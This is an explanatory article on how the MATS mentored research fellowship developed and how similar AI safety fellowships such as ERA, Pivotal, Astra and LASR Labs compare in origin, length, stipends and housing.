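# How the MATS model of mentored research fellowships spread through AI safety

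## What is the MATS model?

MATS, the ML (machine learning) Alignment & Theory Scholars program, is a research fellowship in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It pays people early in their research careers to spend about three months on a safety project under an experienced mentor, in Berkeley, California, or in London. It started as a small trial in late 2021. By 2026 the field had more than twenty research fellowships, and many of them were much like MATS.

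All of these programs do field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of the people in a field rather than doing the field's research. The "MATS model" is the set of design choices that another program could copy from MATS: its length and pay, how it matches participants with mentors, the support it gives participants and the work it expects from them. Some of those choices date from the first trial. MATS added others over the next five years and dropped a few, so a program that copied MATS in 2022 copied a rather different model from the one MATS had in 2026.

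### Why AI safety has mentored fellowships

Most sciences train newcomers through the doctorate, in which a student joins a professor's group and learns by working on the professor's problems. AI safety developed largely outside universities, which had few positions in the field. The field was also small. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues put it at about 500 technical researchers. Many of the people able to supervise a beginner worked at companies and nonprofits, such as Anthropic and Redwood Research, that don't award degrees.

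MATS asked that winter's fellows what they would have done without the program. The most common answer, given by 24%, was research on alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) without a mentor. Another 21% said they would have taken a non-alignment job at a technology company, and only 13% expected to do alignment research with a mentor.

When the organizers announced their summer 2022 program, they argued that plenty of people had the talent for AI safety research and that mundane obstacles kept them out. Would-be researchers knew nobody who could mentor them, had no peers to talk to, could not go months without income, or would not take the risk. A fellowship can remove most of these obstacles with a stipend, a desk and an introduction. Mentors face an obstacle too, because mentoring takes time from their own work. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 74% of mentors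 said that the time they gave to MATS came out of projects they were already pursuing. A fellowship reduces the work for mentors by finding, paying and housing the students, so they only have to mentor.

MATS has always had far more applicants than places. Rocket, Gil and colleagues counted 461 applicants for the summer 2023 program, of whom 69 got in. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application data, reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026. The acceptance rate therefore fell from about 15% to about 5%.

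More researchers applied to mentor at MATS than it had places for, which qualifies the usual claim that experienced supervisors are scarce. Daniel Filan's *MATS mentor selection* reports that 87 people applied for winter 2024–25 and asked for 223 fellows in total, when MATS expected to take 80. For the following summer, 115 applied. MATS had a panel of advisers rate the applicants out of ten, and not all of them scored highly. It took those who scored seven or more, and chose some of those between five and seven to keep the research varied.

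### From a Stanford trial to an independent charity

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, ran the first version of MATS over six weeks in late 2021. The organizers took no open applications. They asked the discussion leaders of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a Cambridge reading course, to name promising participants, and then interviewed the people they named. One alignment researcher, Evan Hubinger, mentored everyone.

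Participants worked ten paid hours a week. They went through Hubinger's reading list, then each picked an existing piece of alignment research, usually a forum post, and wrote a clearer and longer version of it. Hubinger judged the results and decided who would go on to two months of original research on a problem he had listed. The organizers wanted to fill the gap between finishing a reading group and doing alignment research as a job. They also wanted theorists, who reason about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments, hence the "Theory" in the name.

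*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a survey of former fellows, counts the winter 2021–22 cohort as MATS's first. MATS's *Summer 2022* calls the next cohort, which had 31 fellows and seven mentors, the "first full-scale program". Within months, the program had expanded from one mentor's reading list to several research agendas pursued in parallel.

Stanford's part in MATS ended in 2023. *SERI MATS Program*, the announcement for winter 2022–23, describes the program as a joint venture of SERI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research groups like SERI. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, still named SERI as the partner in its grant for the fourth cohort, in summer 2023. In the grants that followed, it named another charity, AI Safety Support, instead. The program dropped "SERI" from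 its name at about the same time.

BERI remained MATS's fiscal sponsor until 2024, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. In that role, it lent MATS its charitable status and handled its donations. MATS incorporated as a nonprofit around the time of its summer 2024 cohort, according to *Guang-Yuan Hao*, MATS's profile of a former fellow. It is now a tax-exempt American charity with a British subsidiary.

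### The parts of the program

Since summer 2022, people have applied to a stream, which is the research area of one mentor or a few mentors together, with its own applicants and projects. The mentor writes the selection questions, which can be hard, and picks the fellows. The organizers called the program "mentor-centered". They thought mentor time was their scarcest resource, so they preferred turning away a strong applicant to admitting a weak one. In summer 2023, acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 31% depending on the mentor, and the mentor at 0% found nobody good enough. In the 2026 version, applicants first choose broad tracks, and MATS reviews them centrally before the streams do. According to *MATS fellow selection*, about 600 of the 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 reached the stage at which streams ranked them.

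MATS included an early training phase from its first trial, and this is the largest part of the design it has since removed. The summer 2022 plan had four weeks of part-time online reading, followed by a two-week "research sprint" in which mentor and applicant tested whether they suited each other. One reader of the announcement objected that a student might turn down other summer work and then lose their place before the research began, and suggested short rotations among several mentors instead. MATS kept the online phase for two more cohorts. By summer 2023 it was clearly failing. That summer's phase was four group sessions on a standard course, Alignment 201. About a quarter of the fellows attended none of them, and only about 15% attended all four. Many mentors had set their own reading, and some had told their fellows to give the course a low priority.

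The following winter, MATS dropped the course and added seven weekly discussions of AI strategy to the research phase. The median fellow attended four of them, just over half of fellows wanted fewer, and the organizers decided to make attendance opt-in.

One stream still has people do some of the work before choosing whom to accept, much as Hubinger did in 2021. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), admitted 30 people to a month of remote training in late 2023 and took ten of them into the research phase, mainly based on a two-week project done in pairs. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) still offered about 32 candidates five weeks online before the final selection.

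The research phase is the core of the program and has taken place mostly in person since summer 2022. Ten of the 60 fellows were remote in summer 2023, and five of 63 the next winter. Mentors meet their fellows at least once a week. Since 2022, MATS has asked mentors for at least an hour, and many give more. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow reported two hours of contact a week, and the average was three.

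The mentor's control over the research varies widely. About a quarter of the summer 2023 fellows had full control over their research direction, about a quarter took an assigned project or picked from a list, and the rest fell somewhere in between. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a newer arrangement, the "megastream", which pools mentors. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects in an opening session, and fellows spend about a week trying some out. In the second week, each fellow gets a project, and whoever pitched it becomes their main mentor.

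Fellows and mentors also work with a research manager, a role that did not exist at the start. MATS's *Winter 2023* dates the first version, a coaching team called Scholar Support, to the winter 2022–23 cohort. Its staff helped fellows with planning, productivity and careers in optional meetings. The organizers had noticed that mentors had perhaps an hour or two a week and spent nearly all of it on technical questions. They had also noticed that fellows hid their difficulties from mentors, because the mentor's opinion decided whether they could stay on. Scholar Support therefore did not share what fellows said with anyone who evaluated them. In summer 2023, 49 of the 60 fellows went at least once, but ten of them accounted for half of all the hours.

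In autumn 2023 a MATS coordinator in London tried holding a compulsory weekly check-in with each fellow mentored by Ethan Perez. The coordinator asked how the project was going, what was blocking it, how much computing power the fellow needed and whether they had feedback for Perez, and then sent Perez a written digest. Perez said he got almost all the value of his own one-to-one meetings from these digests. MATS moved the whole program to this system, called research management, for winter 2023–24.

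It is harder to confide in a manager who reports to your mentor than in a confidential coach, even if, as MATS planned, the manager passes on only what the fellow agrees to. Fellows do not seem to have minded the change much. The median fellow valued Scholar Support at $750 in summer 2023 and research management at $1,000 the following winter, while the median mentor valued research management at $3,000. These figures are guesses, since nobody was paying these sums, but the mentors' higher figure fits a service that MATS had rebuilt largely around what mentors needed to know.

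Two pieces of work mark the fellow's progress. Halfway through comes a written research plan, which sets out the danger that the research addresses, how the project might reduce it, and the steps to carry it out. By summer 2023 every fellow had to write one. Former fellows graded the plans, and many authors reused the text in grant applications. At the end comes a symposium, where each fellow originally gave a ten-minute talk. It fitted into one day in summer 2023, with talks in two rooms at once, and took two days the next winter. By 2025 the format had given way under the numbers: MATS's *Summer 2025* describes ten selected talks and a poster session that covered every fellow's project. (Ninety-eight talks of ten minutes would have run to more than sixteen hours.)

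MATS has held seminars with outside researchers since 2022, when it planned two or three seminars or workshops a week. It hosted 23 seminars in summer 2023 and deliberately cut the number to 12 that winter. Fellows rated seminars as a small part of the program's value and the office, like mentoring, as a significant part.

The office and housing date from the first MATS cohort, and the organizers said in 2022 that collaborations had already come out of them. The summer 2023 fellows worked next door to Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, so that mentors and speakers based there could walk over. The next cohort lived and worked at Lighthaven, a converted inn. *Apply to MATS 7.0*, the announcement for winter 2024–25, also lists shared meals. This is an expensive way to run a research course, and it rests on the belief that newcomers gain as much from the people they work beside as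 from the assigned reading.

The last component is the extension, a further funded period for selected fellows. In 2022 it was little more than a promise of continued funding at the mentor's discretion. It became more definite that October, when Open Philanthropy funded office space and staff time in London for fellows who had started in Berkeley (*Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*, 2022). *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that the 2024 extension lasted four months and had 36 fellows, up from 26 in the previous extension. More than half of them worked from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that houses several fellowships.

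MATS used to base admission on the mentor's endorsement, the grade on the research plan, and whether the fellow had already won independent funding, typically from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker. It treated such a grant as a second opinion on the research. MATS now arranges the funding itself, for six months by default and up to twelve. The acceptance rate has changed little, from 76% of those who applied after summer 2023 to about 80% in recent cohorts.

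### Size and length, cohort by cohort

MATS ran two cohorts a year until 2026 and then moved to three. The table leaves out the 2021–22 trial, which had one mentor and a plan to publish ten to fifteen posts.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Length of program | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 5 weeks online, 8 in person | MATS |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 6 weeks online, 8 in person | MATS |
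| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4 weeks online, 8 in person | Rocket and colleagues |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 10 weeks | Rocket and colleagues |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 10 weeks | MATS |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 10 weeks | Filan |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 10 weeks | MATS |
| Summer 2026 | 120 (planned) | 100 (planned) | 12 weeks | MATS |

MATS reports 87 fellows and more than 50 mentors for the winter 2026 cohort, which came between the last two rows and closed with a symposium on 28 March. MATS scheduled its first autumn cohort for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026. It has announced a return to twelve weeks for winter 2027.

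Descriptions of MATS give two different lengths because the length has changed. Ten weeks was standard from early 2024 to the summer of 2025. Since then the length has varied by cohort, and MATS now describes its main program as lasting 10 to 12 weeks. The autumn cohort may be short because MATS fits three cohorts into a year. The in-person part has grown from eight weeks, but MATS has dropped the online phase for nearly everyone, so the whole program is no longer than it was in 2022, though it is now full-time from the first day.

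The number of mentors has grown faster than the number of fellows. There were more than four fellows per mentor in summer 2022, about two in winter 2024–25, and barely more than one in the plan for summer 2026. Fellows still share mentors, because mentors in pooled streams supervise the same fellows. In winter 2024–25 the median fellow worked alongside two others under the same mentor. With this many mentors, MATS now draws on a large part of the field's senior researchers at any one time, so a new fellowship looking for mentors will often be asking people who have already worked with MATS.

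*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives a total of 446 fellows over four years, but the cohorts from summer 2022 to summer 2025 add up to about 477, presumably because some people took part twice.

### Three pressures that make organizations alike

Programs can come to resemble one another even if nobody has shown that their shared design works best. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell named three pressures that have this effect. Coercive pressure comes from organizations that others depend on, such as funders, when they require or reward a certain form. MATS has faced a mild version of this. Rocket and colleagues write that the number of fellows it could take depended on its funding, which depended in part on how much funders liked the cohort's mentors. Any program with the same funders therefore has a reason to seek similar mentors. Mimetic pressure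 arises when organizations that do not know what works copy one that seems successful. Constellation, which runs the Astra Fellowship, may have done this when it adopted the stipend rate that MATS had just chosen for winter 2023–24, although two programs hiring from the same pool of people might also reach the same figure separately. Normative pressure comes from staff who share training, networks and ideas of good practice, and who carry those ideas between organizations. For example, Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, also sits on the board of LISA and advises Pivotal Research, which runs its own fellowship.

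## Which programs came before MATS, and which came after?

Paid research under a mentor is older than MATS. SERI, the Stanford group that created MATS, was paying students to do it in summer 2020, more than a year before the MATS trial. By summer 2021, groups in Cambridge and Switzerland were running similar programs, which later became the ERA and Pivotal fellowships. MATS therefore cannot be the source of everything that today's fellowships have in common, and some of them, like MATS, trace back to SERI.

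### What would show copying?

A program can't have copied one that didn't exist yet, but starting later doesn't prove that it copied. The best evidence is a founder saying where the idea came from. Without that, one can compare the details of two programs, giving more weight to unusual ones. A shared length of ten weeks is weak evidence, since ten weeks fits into a university summer. An unusual phrase shared by two mission statements is much less likely to be a coincidence.

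Staff moves between the two programs also matter, because staff may have brought a design with them, although they may equally have left because they wanted to do things differently. A program that began unlike MATS may also have later adopted one of its features. This is good evidence of MATS's influence if only MATS had the feature at the time, but much weaker evidence if several programs had it.

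### The oldest programs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, held its first summer fellows program in 2015. It lasted about three weeks, which made it more of a workshop than a research placement. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, also took interns before MATS existed, and they did research with the center's members. An internship like this can take only as many people as one lab's staff can supervise, a limit MATS avoided by drawing its mentors from many employers.

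AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, had no lab backing it. It puts beginners into teams so that they can find out whether safety research suits them. The Long-Term Future Fund (2021) described itself as the camp's most reliable funder. In notes that the fund reprinted in its May 2021 report, one of its managers worried that participants got too little feedback and mentoring. Everyone at the second camp had produced a write-up or some code, but the manager saw no sign that any alignment researcher had commented on this work. When the manager later surveyed some former participants, several said they had benefited a great deal and none had noticed serious harm, but the mentoring did not seem to have improved much.

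MATS later built its whole program around the mentor, but its organizers gave a reason other than this criticism for starting it. Evan Hubinger, the only mentor in the first MATS trial, was a guest manager at the fund for the May 2021 round and probably knew what his colleagues thought of the camp, but that does not show that MATS grew out of their complaint.

Two programs came out of the University of Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a university center that studied large-scale risks to civilization, ran a summer research fellowship that one manager at the Long-Term Future Fund considered good but too small. FHI cancelled it for 2021. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, was also part of the university until 2021, when it began becoming an independent nonprofit. The fund was paying for this change, and the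 manager responsible explained why in its report on grants made through July 2021, guessing that GovAI had achieved most of its impact by training people who went on to do good work there and elsewhere.

GovAI's training began before MATS, though the exact start of its present fellowship is harder to date. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) describes summer and winter fellowships in which early-career people spend three months on a research project. MATS first ran at full scale that same summer, so GovAI is unlikely to have copied the three-month length from MATS.

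The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, also started its fellowship early. Its *Summer Research Fellowship* page lists a round for every year from 2020 to 2026. The center pays its fellows a salary and prefers them to work from its London office.

### Stanford's summer program and its offshoots

SERI launched on 15 May 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Several of these programs grew out of it. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) describes the first summer program. SERI offered undergraduates $7,500 each, expected to fund 10 to 20 projects, and required applicants to write a proposal and find a mentor. Kuhan Jeyapragasan,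 a student who helped design the program, wanted to immerse ambitious students in a full-time network of people and ideas.

MATS shares much of this, including the pay, the mentor, the months of full-time work and the belief that newcomers need peers. But the programs differ greatly in two ways. Stanford students looked for their own mentors, whereas MATS mentors pick their students, and AI was a small part of the Stanford program. Climate change was the most common topic among its first applicants' proposals, which also covered nuclear policy and bioengineering.

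In 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) opened its program to applicants from anywhere in the world. *Summer Research Internship Stanford Existential Risks* (2021) advertised ten weeks of online research and said that junior researchers had few other openings that summer. Staff at Oxford's FHI, whose own fellowship was not running, had offered to help. As a result, the Stanford program had some of Oxford's experience, and from then on it is not possible to say clearly which of the two a later program was following.

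The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) ran its first program that summer. The Long-Term Future Fund agreed to support up to ten students for six weeks, then paid for four more referred by other summer programs that were full. The organizers of these programs evidently knew of one another and saw their programs as substitutes.

CHERI almost certainly modeled itself on Stanford's SERI. In 2020, the Stanford Daily quoted SERI's aim as to "foster engagement from students and professors to produce meaningful work" that would protect humanity's future. The EA Forum's *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative* quotes CHERI's aim as to "foster engagement from students, researchers and professors to produce meaningful work" on global catastrophic risks. Two groups are unlikely to have chosen such similar wording independently. An abstract of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative's *Goals* (2021) also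 describes CHERI as mirroring efforts in the US and the UK, but a language model wrote that abstract, so it is weak evidence on its own.

The evidence that Stanford influenced Cambridge is weaker. Nandini Shiralkar founded the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) in April 2021, eleven months after SERI's launch, and it held its first summer fellowship within months. The timing and design are consistent with SERI having been the model. The similar name is only weak evidence, because BERI, the Berkeley charity that later sponsored MATS, had used the same form before Stanford did. CERI's founders could also have looked to FHI, which was much nearer. Stanford probably influenced Cambridge, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

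People were already copying mentored summer research programs from city to city before the MATS trial began in late 2021. In May of that year, when the Long-Term Future Fund explained its first grant to CHERI, the manager compared the program with those of SERI and FHI and wrote that it would be "terrific" if others could replicate it in places with strong effective altruism groups.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) kept running its older fellowship after it started MATS. In summer 2022 the fellowship ran alongside MATS in Berkeley as a ten-week, paid program that covered biosecurity, nuclear risk and climate change as well as AI (Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, 2022). MATS has since left Stanford, but the older fellowship continues. CISAC, the Stanford security center that hosts it, offered ten weeks of funded research with a mentor in summer 2026 (*Stanford Existential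 Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*).

### How CERI became ERA

Shiralkar explained in *Announcing ERA* (2022) that the CERI fellowship had moved into a new nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), while CERI itself went back to being a Cambridge student group. Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship* also says that she based the ERA program on the CERI fellowship. One reason she gave for the new name was that people kept mixing up CHERI, CERI, SERI, BERI and LERI. She also wanted to be free to run the program in other places. One reader thought it was a mistake to give up the prestige of "Cambridge" to avoid confusion over names.

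ERA has changed a good deal since 2021, but it is hard to attribute the changes to MATS. The biggest change may have been the first. In a comment written before the 2022 round, Shiralkar said the team had reviewed its first summer and developed a "completely different model". At that point MATS was a small trial with one mentor, while CERI was planning for 20 to 30 fellows across several subjects, so CERI had little to learn from MATS about running a program of that size.

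Program length also doesn't show whether the Cambridge fellowship followed MATS. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative advertised ten weeks for 2022. Existential Risk Alliance's *Announcing the ERA Cambridge Summer Research Fellowship* announced eight weeks for 2023, and the cohort due to start in January 2027 will again have ten. MATS did not adopt a ten-week program until early 2024, after Cambridge had already tried one, so ERA's return to ten weeks need not have come from MATS.

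In 2023 ERA still listed biosecurity, climate and nuclear risk beside AI safety, and expected to have supported more than 60 fellows by the end of that summer. By 2025 it had renamed its program the ERA:AI Fellowship and limited it to risks from advanced AI. This made it more like MATS and may reflect MATS's influence, but ERA could also have narrowed its focus because its applicants and funders had become more worried about AI, as many people had by then.

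### How CHERI became Pivotal

In Switzerland, the whole of CHERI became Pivotal Research, which announced that its fourth fellowship, in summer 2024, would take place in London (Pivotal Research, 2024). A reader asked why it was leaving Switzerland for a city that already had similar projects such as ERA and MATS. Pivotal replied that few people in Switzerland worked on catastrophic risks, and that London, especially LISA, would give fellows much better company. It didn't expect the move to make mentors easier to find, because most would meet their fellows online anyway.

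At that stage Pivotal still worked differently from MATS. Applicants submitted their own preliminary proposals, and a research manager helped those accepted improve their proposals and find suitable mentors. They could work on pandemics as well as AI.

Less than two years later, Pivotal Research was offering a different kind of program. To recruit its seventh cohort, it advertised named mentors from Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and elsewhere, each with a topic. Nearly all the topics concerned AI, including those in biosecurity, which were about AI's effect on biological risks. About 70% of recent fellows had gone on to funded extensions of up to six months. Pivotal is the clearest case of an older program becoming more like MATS, which had named mentors, a focus on AI and extensions well before Pivotal did. Pivotal was familiar with MATS's extension program, which it listed in 2024 among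 the attractions of LISA.

Pivotal could have taken the research manager role from either MATS or ERA, since the timing fits both. MATS introduced research management for all its fellows in winter 2023–24, a few months before Pivotal had its own version. But Tilman Räuker, one of Pivotal's new co-directors, had just been a research manager at ERA in Cambridge and could have brought the role with him.

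### Programs that began after MATS

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is better described as a contemporary of MATS than as a descendant. Its organizers announced it in December 2021, when MATS was still in its trial, so they cannot have copied the full-scale MATS program. Their purpose was to bring in ideas from other sciences, and the fellowship pairs researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences with mentors in AI safety. It first ran in summer 2022.

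LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) was formerly called AI Safety Hub Labs. As in MATS, participants work full time for about three months, in this case 12 or 13 weeks at LISA. Unlike MATS, it puts them in teams of three or four under one supervisor, and each team has to write a paper. The teams resemble those of AI Safety Camp, which lacked such supervisors. This resemblance doesn't show that LASR Labs was based on the camp, but an account by the founders of AI Safety Hub Labs could settle the question.

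University student groups started SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, in 2023. It is part-time and remote, so people can do it alongside a degree or a job. Kairos, an organization that runs AI safety talent programs, has since taken it over. In an April 2026 post about AI safety careers, Kairos and Constellation placed SPAR one step before MATS on the usual route to a research job. Preparing people for MATS would be a good reason to make SPAR resemble it in some respects, but it is unclear whether the founders had this in mind in 2023.

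The Astra Fellowship is the program most plausibly derived from MATS. Constellation announced it in autumn 2023, and the first cohort ran from 8 January to 1 April 2024. Constellation planned for about 20 people to spend those 12 weeks doing research in Berkeley with experienced advisers. It covered housing and travel and paid a stipend.

Constellation had already helped to run a machine learning bootcamp called MLAB and a month-long research program with Redwood Research called REMIX. Neither name appears in the history of MATS, and Constellation could have arrived at a longer, mentored program by itself. Still, MATS probably had some influence on Astra, given the matching stipend and the MATS fellows who had worked next door that summer. The two programs have since diverged in length. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists the current version of Astra as five months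 long.

AI companies were the last to adopt the format. Anthropic announced its fellows program in late 2024. Its researchers had already been mentoring for MATS and knew how it worked, so MATS probably had some influence on this program too.

### Few programs in continental Europe

Almost all the in-person programs in this history are in Berkeley, London or Cambridge. The best example from continental Europe is the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI), which held an eight-week fellowship in Geneva in summer 2023. It made a point of inviting people interested in governance because it had good contacts with policy organizations in the city. The fellowship was held in London a year later.

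Pivotal concluded from its Swiss years that a fellowship is a poor way to build a new center of research, because the fellows leave when the season ends. The Long-Term Future Fund had noticed something similar in Geneva in 2021. The local effective altruism group had introduced a surprising number of notable researchers to work on the long-term future, but they typically moved away because the employers were elsewhere.

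AI Safety Camp has served Europeans for longer, and one of the fund's managers supported it in 2019 partly because Europe offered so few ways into alignment work. But it is a team project with less mentoring, and doesn't fit the MATS model well. Larkin's November 2026 map lists a fellowship at HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, among the policy programs. People from continental Europe have joined the field's fellowships, but few fellowships have been kept there.

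### Which programs descend from MATS?

No program in the table below is documented as a copy of MATS. Organizers have documented that some programs grew out of others, but only through renamings and spin-offs, which the third column shows. Constellation and Pivotal are the most likely to have borrowed from MATS, but neither named it as a model when announcing its fellowship.

| Program | First round | Parent or earlier name | Relation to MATS |
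|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI summer fellows | 2015 | MIRI | Independent |
| CHAI internship | Before MATS | CHAI | Independent |
| AI Safety Camp | 2018 | None | Independent |
| Center on Long-Term Risk fellowship | 2020 | Center on Long-Term Risk | Independent |
| Stanford summer fellowship | 2020 | SERI | Older program of the group that created MATS |
| GovAI fellowship | By 2022 | GovAI, formerly at Oxford | Probably independent |
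| ERA | 2021 | CERI | Independent start; later influence unsettled |
| Pivotal | 2021 | CHERI | Independent start; later influence probable |
| PIBBSS | 2022 | None | Independent |
| SPAR | 2023 | University student groups | Unsettled |
| LASR Labs | By 2024 | AI Safety Hub Labs | Unsettled |
| Astra | January 2024 | Constellation | Influence probable |
| Anthropic Fellows | 2025 | Anthropic | Influence probable |

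Settling the remaining cases would require accounts from the people who designed those programs. Further comparison of program lengths and stipends won't help much, because by 2023 a founder could have taken the same features from any of several programs.

### How many programs and fellows are there now?

The best recent count comes from the same April 2026 post, in which Kairos and Constellation wrote that more than 20 technical and policy research fellowships had launched over the past few years. They expected these to train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. They separately counted about seven fellowships for other work, such as running organizations, and expected those to have around 300 fellows.

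Kairos and Constellation do not list the programs, so the total of about 2,000 fellows is hard to check. It averages roughly 100 fellows per program. MATS can reach that, with about 207 people across its winter and summer 2026 cohorts, or around a tenth of the total. Most of the full-time programs described here have been much smaller. Astra began with about 20 fellows, and CERI had about 24 places in 2022. Large part-time programs such as SPAR therefore probably supply much of the total, and the number of fellows doing three months of full-time research in Berkeley or London is likely to be far below 2,000.

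The figure also counts places, so somebody who follows the usual route may do SPAR in the spring and MATS in the autumn and be counted twice. The same post puts the number of researchers now working in AI safety at only "a few thousand". If each place went to a different person, the fellowships would be training about as many people every year as the field's whole research staff.

Both organizations run fellowships, so they are well placed to make the estimate. But they also had a reason to emphasize the amount of research training, because they were using the post to launch a residency for people who do not want to be researchers. Even if the true number is much lower, it is still far higher than in 2020, when Stanford hoped to fund 10 to 20 summer projects, most of them not about AI.

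## How similar are the programs in length, place, pay and size?

MATS, LASR Labs, Pivotal, ERA and Astra are all independently run, full-time and in person. LASR Labs tells applicants that there are "many similar programmes" and names MATS, Pivotal and ERA among them. Four of the five last between 9 and 13 weeks. All five are in Berkeley, London or Cambridge and provide meals, an office and regular supervision. They differ much more in spending. Weekly pay varies by a factor of about two, cohort size by a factor of five or six, and the budget for compute (the computing power that AI experiments need) by even more.

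### Terms of the latest cohorts

The table compares cohorts starting between June 2026 and January 2027. The terms come from MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the LASR Labs announcement, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* and, for Pivotal, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* by Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026). Where a program gives no cohort size, the table uses the size of an earlier cohort.

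| | MATS | LASR Labs | Pivotal | ERA | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 | January 2027 | September 2026 |
| Weeks | 12 | 13 | 9 | 10 | About 21 |
| City | Berkeley or London | London | London | Cambridge | Berkeley, with a London hub |
| Stipend | $19,200 | £15,000 | £6,000 or £8,000 | £10,000 | $8,400 a month |
| Compute | Up to $8,000 or $16,000 a month | No figure | Covered, no figure | Covered, no figure | Up to $15,000 a month |
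| Housing | Provided | Paid from stipend | £2,000 for those not in London | Paid from stipend | None listed |
| Meals | Weekday lunch and dinner | Food provided | Weekday meals | During working hours | Shared daily meals |
| Travel | Covered | Flights covered | Covered | Covered | None listed |
| Fellows | 120 planned (summer 2026) | Teams of 3–4, no total | About 25 | 30–35 | About 20 (2024) |

MATS's higher compute limit is for technical research. Astra's column describes its technical stream. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* lists the same stipend and $2,000 to attend workshops and conferences, but no compute budget.

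Three of the five programs share a building, LISA. LASR Labs and Pivotal both work from it, and Constellation uses it as the London hub for Astra. The organizers give similar reasons for wanting fellows to attend in person. MATS calls daily contact with other fellows and nearby researchers a core part of the program, and Constellation advertises more than 300 visits a week from experts. The city also affects who can attend, because MATS arranges J-1 visas for Berkeley but offers no visa support for London. LASR Labs and ERA both help fellows with British visas.

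Organizers have said less about why their programs last as long as they do. In 2022 SERI fitted eight weeks of research in Berkeley into the American summer break. LASR Labs says its program lasts 13 weeks because participants spend one week comparing possible projects and twelve writing and submitting a paper. It sets aside the first week because it thinks equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in importance.

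A difference of a week or two in length does not seem to matter much. ERA ran for eight weeks in winter 2026 and ten weeks the following summer, on otherwise similar terms. When Pivotal started a separate fellowship on defenses against biological threats in August 2026, it kept the nine-week length and stipends of its AI safety fellowship and said it expected that model to translate well.

### What the stipends come to per week

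The programs quote their pay over different periods, so weekly rates are easier to compare. MATS pays $19,200 for 12 weeks, or $1,600 a week. LASR Labs pays £15,000 for 13 weeks, or £1,154 a week, and ERA pays £10,000 for 10 weeks, or £1,000 a week. Pivotal pays fellows £667 a week and senior fellows £889. Astra pays $8,400 a month, or about $1,940 a week.

MATS also advertises its stipend as $6,400 a month, but it counts a month as four weeks. At $1,600 a week, a fellow earns about $6,930 in an average calendar month. Astra therefore pays about $1,470 a month more than MATS, rather than the $2,000 the advertised figures suggest.

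At an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, LASR Labs pays about $1,500 a week, ERA $1,300, and Pivotal $870 or $1,160. Astra therefore pays the most, followed by MATS, LASR Labs, ERA and Pivotal. LASR Labs would pay more than MATS if the pound rose above about $1.39. All these figures are before tax.

MATS only recently became the second-highest-paying program. Larkin's November 2026 map still lists its pay as $1,250 a week, which was correct for the summer cohort (*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* offered $15,000 for 12 weeks). At that rate, MATS paid less than LASR Labs does now, though it also provided housing.

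### What free housing is worth

Fellows who have to move to Berkeley may well end up with more money at MATS than at Astra. Astra pays $1,470 more a month, but that has to cover rent, so MATS fellows are better off if a room costs more than that. Fellows who already live in Berkeley are better off at Astra.

ERA recently replaced free housing with cash, which gives a rough idea of what organizers think housing is worth. Two listing sites, Opportunity Desk (2025) and Opportunities for Youth (2026), show that ERA paid both its 2026 cohorts at a rate of £34,125 a year and housed them for free. That salary is about £656 a week. For January 2027, ERA raised the pay to £1,000 a week and stopped providing rooms, saying that it had set the stipend with housing costs in mind. Fellows now have an extra £344 a week for rent, or about £1,490 a month. Those who find a cheaper room gain from the change,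 and those who can't lose by it. (ERA still promised lodging on its home page in August 2026, but its answers to applicants now say that it doesn't provide any.)

At $1.30 to the pound, £344 is about $450. If a room in Berkeley costs as much as ERA allowed for one in Cambridge, rent would exceed the extra $340 a week that Astra pays.

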